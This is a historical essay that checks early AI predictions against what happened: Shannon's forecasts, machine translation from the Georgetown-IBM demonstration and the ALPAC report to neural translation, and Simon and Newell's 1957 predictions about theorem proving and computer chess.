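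Shannon's forecast about translation is harder to judge because he did not say how good a translation had to be. He wrote that solutions to problems like these range in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, and that people might be satisfied with a machine that designed good filters, if not always the best ones. A machine that replaced each word with one from a dictionary would arguably have been enough. By 1960 he was saying only that machines translated "to a certain extent". If he meant translations that a reader could rely on without a human translator's help, his forecast was wrong by decades.

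### What computers lacked in 1953

The editors of an engineering journal asked Shannon to write *Computers and Automata* and to include some speculation about the future. He was enthusiastic about machines that would translate, play games and coordinate senses with movement. But he also carefully listed the ways computers differed from brains, and thought these differences might show what the best brain models of the time lacked.

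The most obvious difference between brains and computers was size. A brain has about 10^10 nerve cells, roughly a million times the number of switching elements in the largest computers of the time. Shannon repeated a joke by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch that a computer with that many vacuum tubes would need the Empire State Building to house it and Niagara Falls to power it. With transistors, it would be the size of an ordinary house and use some hundreds of kilowatts, compared with 25 watts for a brain. Shannon thought a millionfold gap made it almost meaningless to extrapolate from one to the other, whereas Turing had told Jefferson that size was what mattered.

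Shannon was more concerned about how computers were organised. One wrong connection could make a computer produce gibberish, while a brain worked for decades with components that were probably no more reliable. Brains largely organised themselves, adapted to an enormous variety of situations and could find a stored memory by many routes. Digital computers, he wrote, "look like idiot savants". They were far better than people at long calculations, but when programmers tried to make them do other things, their whole organisation seemed "clumsy and inappropriate".

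Computers could also barely sense or act on the physical world. The speech recogniser Audrey could distinguish the ten spoken digits, and another machine could read type, but Shannon found both "pathetic by comparison" with the ear and the eye. A computer-controlled milling machine at MIT could move the piece it was cutting in three independent ways, whereas a person's arms and hands can move in about sixty.

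Shannon compared the state of the art in machine learning to Mark Twain's remark about the weather, presumably the one that everybody talks about it but nobody does anything about it. This was a little unfair to himself, since he had built a mechanical mouse, controlled by about 110 relays, that learned its way through a maze of 25 squares. The mouse found the goal by trial and error. After that, it could go straight there from any square it had visited, and if someone moved the walls, it would replace the old route with a new one. But it only memorized each maze square by square, so learning one did not make it any quicker at the next.

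Here, in 1953, Shannon named most of the obstacles that robot builders would run into over the next twenty years. Seven years later he sounded much more confident.

### The robot in "10 or 15 years"

*The Thinking Machine* was an hour-long programme that CBS News made with MIT. In it, the actor David Wayne visits MIT and keeps asking Jerome Wiesner, who ran its electronics research laboratory, whether machines really think. In the opening, a man identified only as "Scientist 2" in MIT's transcript confidently expects that within 10 or 15 years the laboratories will produce something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

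The speaker was Shannon. In October 1960 the programme's sponsor, the industrial company American Machine & Foundry, issued a press release titled *Can Machines Really Think?*. The release attributes the sentence to him twice, once at the opening of the programme and once in a longer statement near the end, in wording almost identical to MIT's transcript. MIT also lists Shannon among the scientists who appear in the film. The release helps to identify the transcript's "Scientist 1", who will not agree that machines think until he sees one produce something new, because it attributes the same objection to the biologist Patrick Wall. Speakers might be mixed up in a press release, but the matching transcript and the cast list leave no good reason to doubt that the forecast is Shannon's.

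The film was broadcast on Wednesday 26 October 1960. The release gives the time as 10 to 11 p.m. that day, and a New York Times article of 2 October lists the same day and hour for the first programme in a new science series, *Tomorrow*. Two later accounts, *"The Thinking Machine" (1960)* (2025) and *CBS and MIT's 1960 Documentary On AI Is a Gem* (2019), confirm that it aired that night. The year 1961 comes from MIT's centennial, which the film commemorated, according to the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for *The Thinking Machine, from the "Tomorrow" documentary series*. Shannon's 10 or 15 years therefore ran out between 1970 and 1975.

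Shannon's closing statement gives a better idea of what he meant by "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame." He said that the machines so far had each been designed for a specific mental task, such as translating a little, proving theorems or playing checkers. He wanted to see a more general system with three parts: sense organs like an eye or an ear; a large, flexible computer that could learn from experience, form concepts and do logic; and something like a hand to act on the world. He said people were making rapid progress on all three.

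The film's main demonstration showed that the middle part still needed much work. Douglas Ross and his colleagues at MIT had programmed the TX-0 computer to write short Westerns in which a robber hides in a shack and a sheriff comes after him. They gave the program objects, such as a gun, a table, a glass and a bottle of whiskey, and rules for using them. At each point where the story could branch, the program gave every possible action a weight based on the situation, then chose one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

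An MIT memorandum that survives with American Machine & Foundry's release explains how this worked when the sheriff fired at a robber he could see. The weights were normally 10 for a hit, 60 for a slight wound and 10 for a miss, so he hit the robber one time in eight. If the sheriff was already wounded, the weights for a slight wound and a miss rose to 70 and 40, and his chance of a hit fell to one in twelve. The robber's drinking affected the weights in the same way, so he lost about three gunfights out of four.

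Ross's group spent a month planning the program and two weeks correcting it, after which it could write a play in about two minutes. It could also make mistakes that no human author would. In one script, the sheriff put his gun in the robber's holster, poured whiskey into a glass and drank from the bottle. The program had rules about holsters and glasses but no information about what they were for, and it could use only the objects and actions that people had typed into a list. Ross thought the chance of creating an electronic Euripides was negligible.

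By 1975, laboratories had connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers, so in a very limited sense Shannon's eye and hand existed. The machines worked in carefully prepared surroundings, and hardly anyone would have recognised them as the robots of science fiction. None of them had a general ability to learn from experience and form concepts. The forecast failed mainly because they lacked this ability, which Shannon had singled out in 1953 as something people talked about but did little to achieve. The language models that passed as human in about 2023 did form concepts from examples, but they learned from text rather than through eyes and hands of their own.

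It is hard to say why Shannon was so confident in 1960. He was speaking in a popular television programme with an advertiser behind it, and Selfridge went further in the same film, saying that machines would think "in our lifetime". But Shannon's forecast opens the programme, and he repeats it at the end after describing the robot's three parts, so he did not make it carelessly.

His other remarks from these years were more cautious. On a panel in 1961 he said that nobody could yet describe the brain exactly, and that pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer. He had some experience with alternatives to digital computers, having built a machine with Moore in the early 1950s that played the board game Hex using a network of electrical resistors. It won about 70 per cent of its games when it moved first, and it evaluated positions well, which was difficult for digital computers.

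Shannon's view that pattern recognition would need a new kind of computer was closer to the truth in practice than in principle. Digital computers are universal, so no new kind was strictly necessary, and present-day neural networks run on digital chips. But these networks became useful with chips that carry out enormous numbers of simple operations in parallel, while the computers Shannon knew did one operation at a time.

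In a 1963 article, Shannon wrote that translation requires a grasp of meaning, which he had not mentioned when he listed translating machines among the possibilities of the immediate future. He also wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". This does not strictly contradict the film's forecast of a robot like those of science fiction by 1975, since a robot could resemble them without being smarter than people. Still, it is hard to believe that he expected such a robot by 1975 when he wrote the article.

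Shannon did much better with a forecast about society that did not depend on machines being able to think. In a 1959 lecture at the University of Pennsylvania, he said that the twentieth century would see a great upsurge in "this whole information business", meaning collecting information and transmitting it from place to place. Snow College's *Shannon after Bell Labs* quotes the lecture from a history of Bell Laboratories.

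### Robots and dogs

Shannon was seventy when the journalist Anthony Liversidge interviewed him for the magazine Omni, which published the conversation in August 1987. Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* includes Shannon's last well-known forecasts. Liversidge asked whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon answered, "I am rooting for machines", and added that he had always been on their side. His wife Betty remarked that some people got very angry when he said so.

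He then said that machines might be able to do almost everything better than people "within a century or so." He noted that cars already moved faster than people and that machines did all kinds of factory work better. He expected the "highly intellectual stuff" to come later, but said it wouldn't surprise him at all. This timescale is very different from the film's, though "almost everything" is also a much higher standard. The century ends around 2087, so the forecast's deadline has not passed. Machines that can hold a conversation arrived 36 years into that period.

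Liversidge asked Shannon whether robots would ever be complex enough to be people's friends, and Shannon said that this was "quite a way away". Liversidge then asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot, and Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, since microchips kept getting smaller and faster. He could visualise a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans", but he gave no date for it.

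In Liversidge's text of the interview, Shannon said he was rooting for machines when asked about chess computers, which he liked watching improve, and he mentioned dogs when the subject was friendship. People who quote the interview often combine the two answers, so that he looks forward to a time when humans are the robots' dogs and says he is rooting for the machines. The combined version wrongly suggests that he hoped robots would take over. Liversidge notes that Omni printed the interview in a slightly different form, so the magazine's editing may account for some of the variation in wording.

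## Fully automatic translation within a few years

In 1948, Shannon listed a translating machine among the developments of the immediate future. Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, had already been thinking about one for several years, and in March 1947 he had suggested the idea to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Translation* (Weaver, 1949) reprinted their letters and added further ideas. In *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, the historian Hutchins (1999) considers *Translation* probably the most influential publication of the early days of machine translation.

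Weaver treated translation as a kind of codebreaking. During the war, a mathematician had enciphered about 100 words of Turkish, and a colleague had recovered the text without knowing Turkish or even what language it was in. Weaver took this as a sign that all languages share statistical patterns. He told Wiener that when he looked at an article in Russian, he imagined it was really in English but "coded in some strange symbols".

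Wiener thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical translation scheme to be very promising. Unlike someone decoding a simple cipher, a translator has no fixed key and must decide, for example, whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. Weaver suggested that a machine could settle this by looking at N words on either side. But it could not store every possible phrase, because even with a vocabulary of only 2,000 words and N = 2, there are 2,000^5 = 3.2 × 10^16 five-word sequences. Weaver recognized this problem and hoped somebody would find a more efficient way to use the context.

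He wrote that a "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable but that one with a stated percentage of error was almost surely attainable, though he gave no date for it.

### Six rules and 250 words

Léon Dostert was much more confident. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and now ran the language institute at Georgetown University. He went to a 1952 conference on machine translation as a sceptic and came back wanting to prove in public that it could work. His colleague Paul Garvin devised the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them for the IBM 701, the predecessor of the 704.

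Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a Russian-to-English translation program at IBM's New York headquarters on 7 January 1954. An operator who knew no Russian punched more than 60 Russian sentences onto cards, and the machine printed each one in English within a few seconds. The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, each with at most two English equivalents.

*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) explains how the program translated one of the sentences that most impressed journalists. The dictionary split many Russian words into a stem and an ending, and gave each entry up to three codes. One code determined which rule the program applied. The others were labels that the rules checked for in neighbouring entries.

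| Dictionary entry | English choices | What the program did | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | copied it | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | found code 222 on the next entry, so took the second choice | angle |
| -a | of / nothing | found no code 23 just before, so took the first choice and put it in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | copied it | is determined |
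| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | found code 25 on the next word, so took the second choice | the relation |
| -yem | by / nothing | found no code 23, so put "by" in front | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of / nothing | found no code 23, so put "of" in front | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of / nothing | found no code 23, so put "of" in front | of arc |
| k | to / for | found code 221 on the next entry, so took the first choice | to |
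| radyius- and -u | radius; to / nothing | found code 23 on "k", so printed nothing for the ending | radius |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius", which is good English apart from a missing article or two. But Garvin had chosen the codes to suit the sentences. For example, one rule translated the ending -a as "of". The Russian word for magnitude also ends in -a, but there the ending marks the subject of the sentence and has no English equivalent. The dictionary stored that word whole, so the rule did not apply to it. If Garvin had split it like the others, the output would have been "of magnitude".

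The sentences also avoided most of what makes Russian difficult. They contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses, and nearly all their verbs were in the third person. The dictionary held two of the many possible translations of the Russian preposition "k". To apply a rule, the program checked only adjacent words. With a larger vocabulary, it could have translated more sentences about making starch from potatoes, but only if they followed the patterns it already had. When Georgetown received money for a full-scale project in 1956, the researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

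### "Five, perhaps three years hence"

At the demonstration, Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), a press release dated the following day, reported the prediction, and Kenny's *Robot translates nimbly* (1954) quoted the same words in the Christian Science Monitor. The predicted date was therefore between 1957 and 1959.

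Dostert seems to have meant technical fields such as chemistry by "functional areas", each with its own dictionary. He said it was not yet possible to put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. He was much less cautious about the remaining work, estimating that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules.

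The newspapers mixed this forecast with others. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported on the front page of the New York Times that IBM would have a special translating computer ready within three to five years, and that the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the linguistic part by then. Ubell (1954), in the New York Herald Tribune, applied Dostert's estimate of three to five years to machines that would read printed Russian without anyone having to punch cards.

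Others were still making such forecasts when Dostert's deadline passed. Erwin Reifler, who led a large group in Seattle, believed that researchers would before long solve the remaining linguistic problems for a number of important languages. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, had toured the American groups in late 1958 and thought this was an illusion.

### The box in the pen

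When Bar-Hillel organised his first survey of machine translation in 1952, he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and about $3 million a year to spend. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) acknowledged that they had solved many problems, but said that these were the simplest ones.

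Bar-Hillel's best-known argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). In his example, a little boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The text continues, "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Most other languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose.

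In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," the box is a toy box. An English reader knows that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained the sizes of things. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer choose the right meaning.

Bar-Hillel blamed Weaver for the belief that enough context would always settle the meaning of a word. He argued that this was true for intelligent readers, because they bring their own knowledge to the text, but not necessarily for a computer. Some colleagues hoped to pick the right sense from related words nearby, and he gave them a counterexample. In "The pen was in the inkstand", the word "inkstand" correctly suggests a writing pen. It suggests the same in "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" actually means an enclosure. The two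 sentences contain the same words, so a program that only checks which words are present cannot tell them apart.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they could not give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, since people can infer endless facts from the ones they know. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

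Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and he was prepared to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought ambiguity in general was a far bigger problem than his colleagues realised. If every word in a 20-word Russian sentence had two English equivalents on average, there might be tens of thousands of possible renderings. A program that left only four words undecided, with three choices each, would cut these to 3^4 = 81, but the remaining choices would be the hard ones. He estimated that existing methods left at least five or six words undecided in an average sentence.

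Grammar adds ambiguity of its own. A parse is an analysis of which words in a sentence belong together. In the sentence about the angle, four phrases follow the verb: "by the relation", "of length", "of arc" and "to radius". The first has to go with the verb. As far as English grammar is concerned, each of the others can go with the verb or with one of the nouns between, as long as the connections do not cross. With n such phrases, the number of parses is:

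(2n)! ÷ (n! × (n + 1)!)

A noun followed by four prepositional phrases can be parsed in 14 ways, one followed by eight in 1,430 and one followed by twelve in 208,012. People seldom notice more than one parse, because they know which meaning makes sense. Before researchers tried to parse ordinary sentences by computer, most linguists had not realised how ambiguous those sentences were.

Translation had therefore reached two of the limits at once. The number of combinations grew explosively, and the machines lacked the knowledge needed to reduce it. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the work had met a "semantic barrier" and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text. Shannon had made a similar remark the year before.

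### What the ALPAC committee compared

The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964. The Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation for about a decade and wanted advice. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the committee, which published its conclusions in *Language and Machines* (1966).

The committee defined machine translation as going from foreign text to useful English text without human translation or editing. It found that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine in this sense, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project had tried to produce useful translations but had needed people to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than human translations and cost more.

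The committee judged quality partly by reading tests from 1965. Readers answered questions about Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the Air Force's machine, and the same output corrected by an editor. Readers of the raw and corrected machine output did worse on every measure than readers of the human translation.

| Version and subject | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
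|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output, physics | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Corrected output, physics | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Raw output, earth sciences | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Corrected output, earth sciences | 5% | 11% | 23% |

These losses are smaller than the samples in the report might suggest. The samples come from four systems that translated the same Russian article on space biology. The Air Force's system wrote "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues", because the Russian word for "cell" also means "cage" and the word for "tissue" also means "fabric". The system at Ispra in Italy, which was essentially Georgetown's, translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another system printed alternatives, such as "world/peace", and left the reader to choose.

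Below these samples, the committee printed some of the much smoother sentences from the 1954 demonstration. Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid because Dostert's team had built their program around those sentences. His objection is a good defence of the later systems, but it also confirms how misleading the demonstration had been.

The committee found no economic case for the machine either. Translation by the Air Force's machine and its editors cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for translators on the government's staff and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, so this price is not quite comparable, but the service was still far cheaper. There was no shortage of translators, as the freelance service had 4,000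 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

Computers were more useful as assistants. At a West German military translation agency, a computer printed a list of the technical terms in each document with their German equivalents. Translators without the list took 66 per cent longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. This supports Bar-Hillel, who had urged researchers to aim for a partnership between people and machines, although he had wanted people to correct the machine's translation. He thought that this method might soon be commercially competitive, but on ALPAC's figures it was not yet.

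### Whether ALPAC ended American funding

ALPAC recommended less support for projects aimed at practical machine translation in the short term. It wanted the government to improve human translation, with suitable machine aids, and to pay for computer research on language for its own scientific value. Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year for this research, spread over four or five centres. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation, about $20 million over ten years.

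According to the usual account, repeated in Language Log's *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights*, the ALPAC report eliminated nearly all American government support for machine translation for more than two decades. Some people say it eliminated all support. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says more carefully that it ended substantial funding for some twenty years.

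Nelson (1967) reported in Science that work continued at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. The Texas group published a feasibility study of fully automatic high-quality translation in December 1971, with a contribution from Bar-Hillel. The Air Force also kept its machine running. Troike (1976) wrote that the systems at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base and at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, were still producing thousands of usable translations a year. But he also described the "virtual elimination" of government support and noted that the research behind those systems was nearly twenty years old.

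The decline had also begun before the ALPAC report came out in November 1966. Groups at Harvard, MIT, Berkeley, Michigan and the University of Washington had stopped by the end of 1965. The report sped up the decline and made the subject disreputable. Slocum recalls in *Later Years* that when Texas hired him to direct its translation project in 1979, he was an expert in processing language by computer but knew virtually nothing about machine translation. He attributed this to the report.

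Some people at the time thought the committee had been unfair. Titus (1967) complained that its data were probably two years old. Newer figures might have improved the cost comparison, but the machines would still have lacked the knowledge needed for translation.

### Translation learned from text

Bar-Hillel believed he could show that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His argument does not support a claim this strong. He showed that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but to conclude that a machine could never have it, he assumed that people would have to write it down as an encyclopedia. Elsewhere in the same survey, he wrote that only machines able to learn, in a sophisticated sense, could consistently produce high-quality translations, which leaves open the possibility that such a machine could be built.

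He did not expect the knowledge to come from statistics, which he thought other researchers overrated. Around 1990, however, a group at IBM built translation programs almost entirely from statistics. They used the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both English and French. From millions of paired sentences, a program could estimate how often one word corresponded to another, without anyone writing a rule. For a foreign sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of:

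P(e) × P(f | e)

P(e) is the probability that someone would write the English text e, and P(f | e) is the probability that the foreign text f would be its translation. This is Weaver's idea of treating a foreign text as coded English. According to History of Information's *The Origin of Statistical Machine Translation*, people have called his memorandum the origin of the method.

The formula avoids the mistranslation "cages of different fabrics". If the Russian words fit "cages" and "fabrics" just as well as "cells" and "tissues", P(f | e) is the same for both versions. But English writers mention cells of different tissues far more often, so P(e) is higher for the correct version, and the program chooses it without any explicit facts about biology.

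Sentences about pens were harder, because these programs usually looked at only a few neighbouring words at a time. "The box was in the pen" and "The ink was in the pen" end in the same three words, so a program with a three-word window had no basis for translating "pen" differently. A longer window would have helped only if the exact sequence had occurred often enough to count, and most long sequences never occur twice. Weaver had noticed the same rapid growth in the number of possible phrases in 1949.

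Neural networks got around this problem from about 2014. They represent each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways. Training on sentences about ink can therefore help a network translate a sentence about paint, even if that sentence was not in its training data. A technique called attention lets the network use any word in the passage, however distant, when it chooses the next word of the translation. Google switched its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. The following year, its researchers introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, and tested it on translation. Large language models use the same design.

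Such a network is trained on text that often describes people putting toys in playpens and ink in pens. It can predict these words better if its weights reflect which objects fit inside which, even though it has no table of the sizes of boxes and pens. Weaver was right that the surrounding words contain enough information to choose the meaning, though using it requires outside knowledge, as Bar-Hillel argued. Neither foresaw that a machine could get most of that knowledge from other texts.

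This would have been extremely difficult in 1960, even if someone had known the method. Bar-Hillel estimated that punching Russian text onto cards cost about half a cent a word. At that rate, a hundred million words, a small collection by present standards, would have cost $500,000, a third of what he thought the United States spent on all machine translation research in 1958. An IBM 704 would have taken about 11 hours just to read that many words from tape once, assuming each word of text filled one word of storage, and training also requires a vast number of calculations on each word.

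The annual Conference on Machine Translation runs the best-known comparison of current systems. In 2025 its organisers tested 60 systems on 30 language pairs, and people judged the results for about half of the pairs. The organisers chose difficult passages because easy ones no longer separated the best systems. General-purpose language models did best overall, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was at or near the top in most of the pairs that people judged. Linguists had not written a grammar or dictionary for any of these models.

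For ordinary prose in widely used languages, judges now often rate the best machine translations about as highly as professional ones. Bar-Hillel's standard was the work of an average qualified translator, mistakes included, so his claim of impossibility was wrong for this kind of text. Dostert's forecast, which covered only technical fields in several languages, came true about half a century late. The Russian translations that Troike described in 1976 were usable but covered only part of what Dostert had predicted.

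Translation quality is much lower for languages with little written text to learn from, which includes most of the world's languages. Systems also have trouble with slang, wordplay and keeping terms consistent across long documents. Sometimes the source text lacks information the translation needs. The English "my cousin" can refer to a man or a woman, but French requires a choice, so without clarification a system will usually output a guess.

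Translation errors are most troublesome when the text reads well. Bar-Hillel warned in 1960 against programs that would produce smooth text with a "95%" chance of being correct, because readers would have few clues to the mistakes. He preferred clumsy output that showed where the translation was uncertain. Neural systems instead produce fluent text, even when they leave out a "not" or change a dose. A reader who does not know the original language has no way to notice such errors, so it is still sensible to have a human translator check contracts and medical instructions.

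## Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957, about a year before Dostert's forecast for machine translation was due, Herbert Simon predicted four other achievements within ten years. He was speaking at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to plan such things as production and transport. Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, studied how people make decisions and worked closely with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served mainly the US Air Force. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of the talk, described it as their joint work.

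They predicted that within ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competition.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Psychologists would express most of their theories as computer programs, or as "qualitative statements" about what such programs are like.

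The deadline was therefore 14 November 1967. Simon said "will" each time, where Minsky would later say "may". Only the chess forecast is easy to check, though, because the others depend on what counts as "important", "considerable" and "most". Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk but cuts off the fourth forecast after "qualitative statements". That shortened version could hardly have failed, since most psychological theories were already qualitative statements.

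Simon told his audience that operations research had dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known calculation. Most executive decisions are not well structured. Some, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, need an answer in words rather than numbers, and for many others no practical method of calculation exists. Chess is a problem of the second kind, because its rules are exact but nobody can calculate the best move. Simon believed that heuristics would let computers handle such problems.

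Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, and others played fair checkers or rudimentary chess. His main evidence was a program that he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw of RAND.

### The Logic Theorist

The program was the Logic Theorist, which first ran in 1956. It looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The theorems it attempted concern statements built with "or", "not" and "implies".

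One of the first says that if p implies not-p, then not-p. The program had an axiom to start from:

(A or A) → A

It could put any statement in place of A, and not-p gives:

(not-p or not-p) → not-p

Whitehead and Russell define "p → q" as "not-p or q", so the part in brackets can also be written p → not-p. This gives the theorem:

(p → not-p) → not-p

For harder theorems, the Logic Theorist worked backwards. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Several theorems might fit, each leading to a new problem that could branch in the same way, so the program was searching a tree. It used rules of thumb to drop problems that looked too complicated and to try known theorems that resembled the goal.

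Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems of the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. One proof was shorter than the one in the book. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned down a paper that listed the program as a co-author.

The Logic Theorist was an impressive program for 1956, but weak evidence that a machine would soon prove an important new theorem. All 52 theorems were already known, and they belong to an unusually easy part of logic. A statement with three letters has only 2^3 = 8 combinations of true and false, so a computer can check whether it always holds by trying them all. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 with a systematic method instead of rules of thumb. His program proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia*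 in less than three minutes of calculation.

Simon and Newell could reply that they wanted to know how people find proofs, not how to find them fastest, which is a good defence of the Logic Theorist as psychology. But their forecast about theorems depended on heuristics that still worked when trying every possibility was impossible, and the chapter from *Principia* could not test whether the program's heuristics would.

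### Looking twice as far ahead

Early researchers believed that anyone who found the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour, according to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes.

Chess players were less impressed. A chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers reading about the RAND chess program behind the forecast and laughing, because he "knew too much about chess". (He also remembers the talk as a presidential address of 1956, which is wrong on the date.)

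The most useful idea in computer chess was alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that cannot affect the choice of move. McCarthy suggested it around the time of the Dartmouth workshop, and Newell, Shaw and Simon used a form of it. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine end points. One good reply is enough to reject each of White's two weaker moves, so at best the program examines five end points: three for the best move and one for each of the others.

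The same reasoning works for deeper trees. To be sure what a position is worth, the program has to establish two things:

- White can get at least that much. This takes one good move at each of White's turns, but all of Black's replies.
- Black can hold White to that much. This takes one good reply at each of Black's turns, but all of White's moves.

With b choices at each of d steps, and d even, each part has b^(d/2) end points. The two parts share one line of play, so the smallest possible number is:

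2 × b^(d/2) − 1

With 30 choices at each turn, a search of eight half-moves (four by each side) has 30^8 end points, or about 656 billion. In the best case, alpha-beta search examines only 2 × 810,000 − 1 = 1,619,999 of them and chooses the same move. A program can therefore look about twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

Pruning saves the most when the program tries the best move first every time, but a program that could do that would not need to search. If the program tries moves in the worst order, pruning saves nothing. Programmers got fairly close to the best case by having the program first try captures and moves that had done well in a shallower search.

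Even with alpha-beta search, the search tree grows exponentially with depth. In the best case, it grows as if there were about 5.5 choices at each step, the square root of 30. A computer 1,000 times faster can then search about four half-moves deeper, compared with two without alpha-beta.

### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

Like Shannon, most programmers of the 1950s and 1960s wanted the machine to consider only sensible moves. Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM finished such a program for the 704 in 1957. It picked seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four half-moves ahead, which gives 7^4 = 2,401 final positions and 2,800 positions in all. It took about eight minutes per move, or roughly six positions a second, and played like a weak amateur.

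Move selection stayed weak because it has to be right nearly every time, as a strong opponent needs only one mistake to win. A program that discards the one good move once in twenty turns has about a 13 per cent chance (0.95^40) of getting through a 40-move game without doing so.

Simon helped explain why masters do so much better. In 1973 he and William Chase showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. A master could replace most of the pieces if the position came from a real game, but did little better than a beginner if the pieces were placed at random. Simon estimated that masters recognise about 50,000 patterns, which bring good moves to mind without a search, but no master could have listed them for a programmer.

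When the deadline arrived in November 1967, the best-known program was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. It used about 50 rules to select moves. That year it became the first program to beat a person in a chess tournament, and it also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised the field. Its rating was still roughly 1,200 points below the world champion's. The standard formula for the score a player can expect against an opponent rated D points higher is:

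1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

With D = 1,200, this comes to 1 ÷ 1,001, or about one point in a thousand games, so the chess forecast had failed by a wide margin.

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and other researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. The stakes eventually reached £1,250. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University, and won by 3½ to 1½, losing one game. Levy was much weaker than the world champion, so eleven years after Simon's deadline the programs were still far from world-championship strength.

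In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote Chess 4.7, had given up selecting plausible moves. Their program examined every move to a fixed depth with alpha-beta search and then followed captures further. This was simpler to write, and the program no longer discarded good moves. The program also improved with each faster computer. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the benefit of searching deeper by playing versions of his program Belle against each other. He found that each extra half-move of depth added about 200 rating points, though less at greater depths.

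IBM's Deep Blue took this approach furthest, with 480 chips built only for chess. In May 1997 it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½.

| Program | Year | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program | 1957 | about 6 | played like a weak amateur |
| Chess 4.7 | 1978 | about 3,600 | lost to David Levy |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | about 200 million | beat Garry Kasparov |
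| AlphaZero | 2018 | about 60,000 | beat Stockfish, a leading chess program |

Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, which would have taken Bernstein's program nearly 200 years. Deep Blue's strength also came from its designers' work with grandmasters on its opening moves and on the thousands of features it used to score a position. Still, once programmers had a method that could use more computing power, the main limit on computer chess was how much of it they had.

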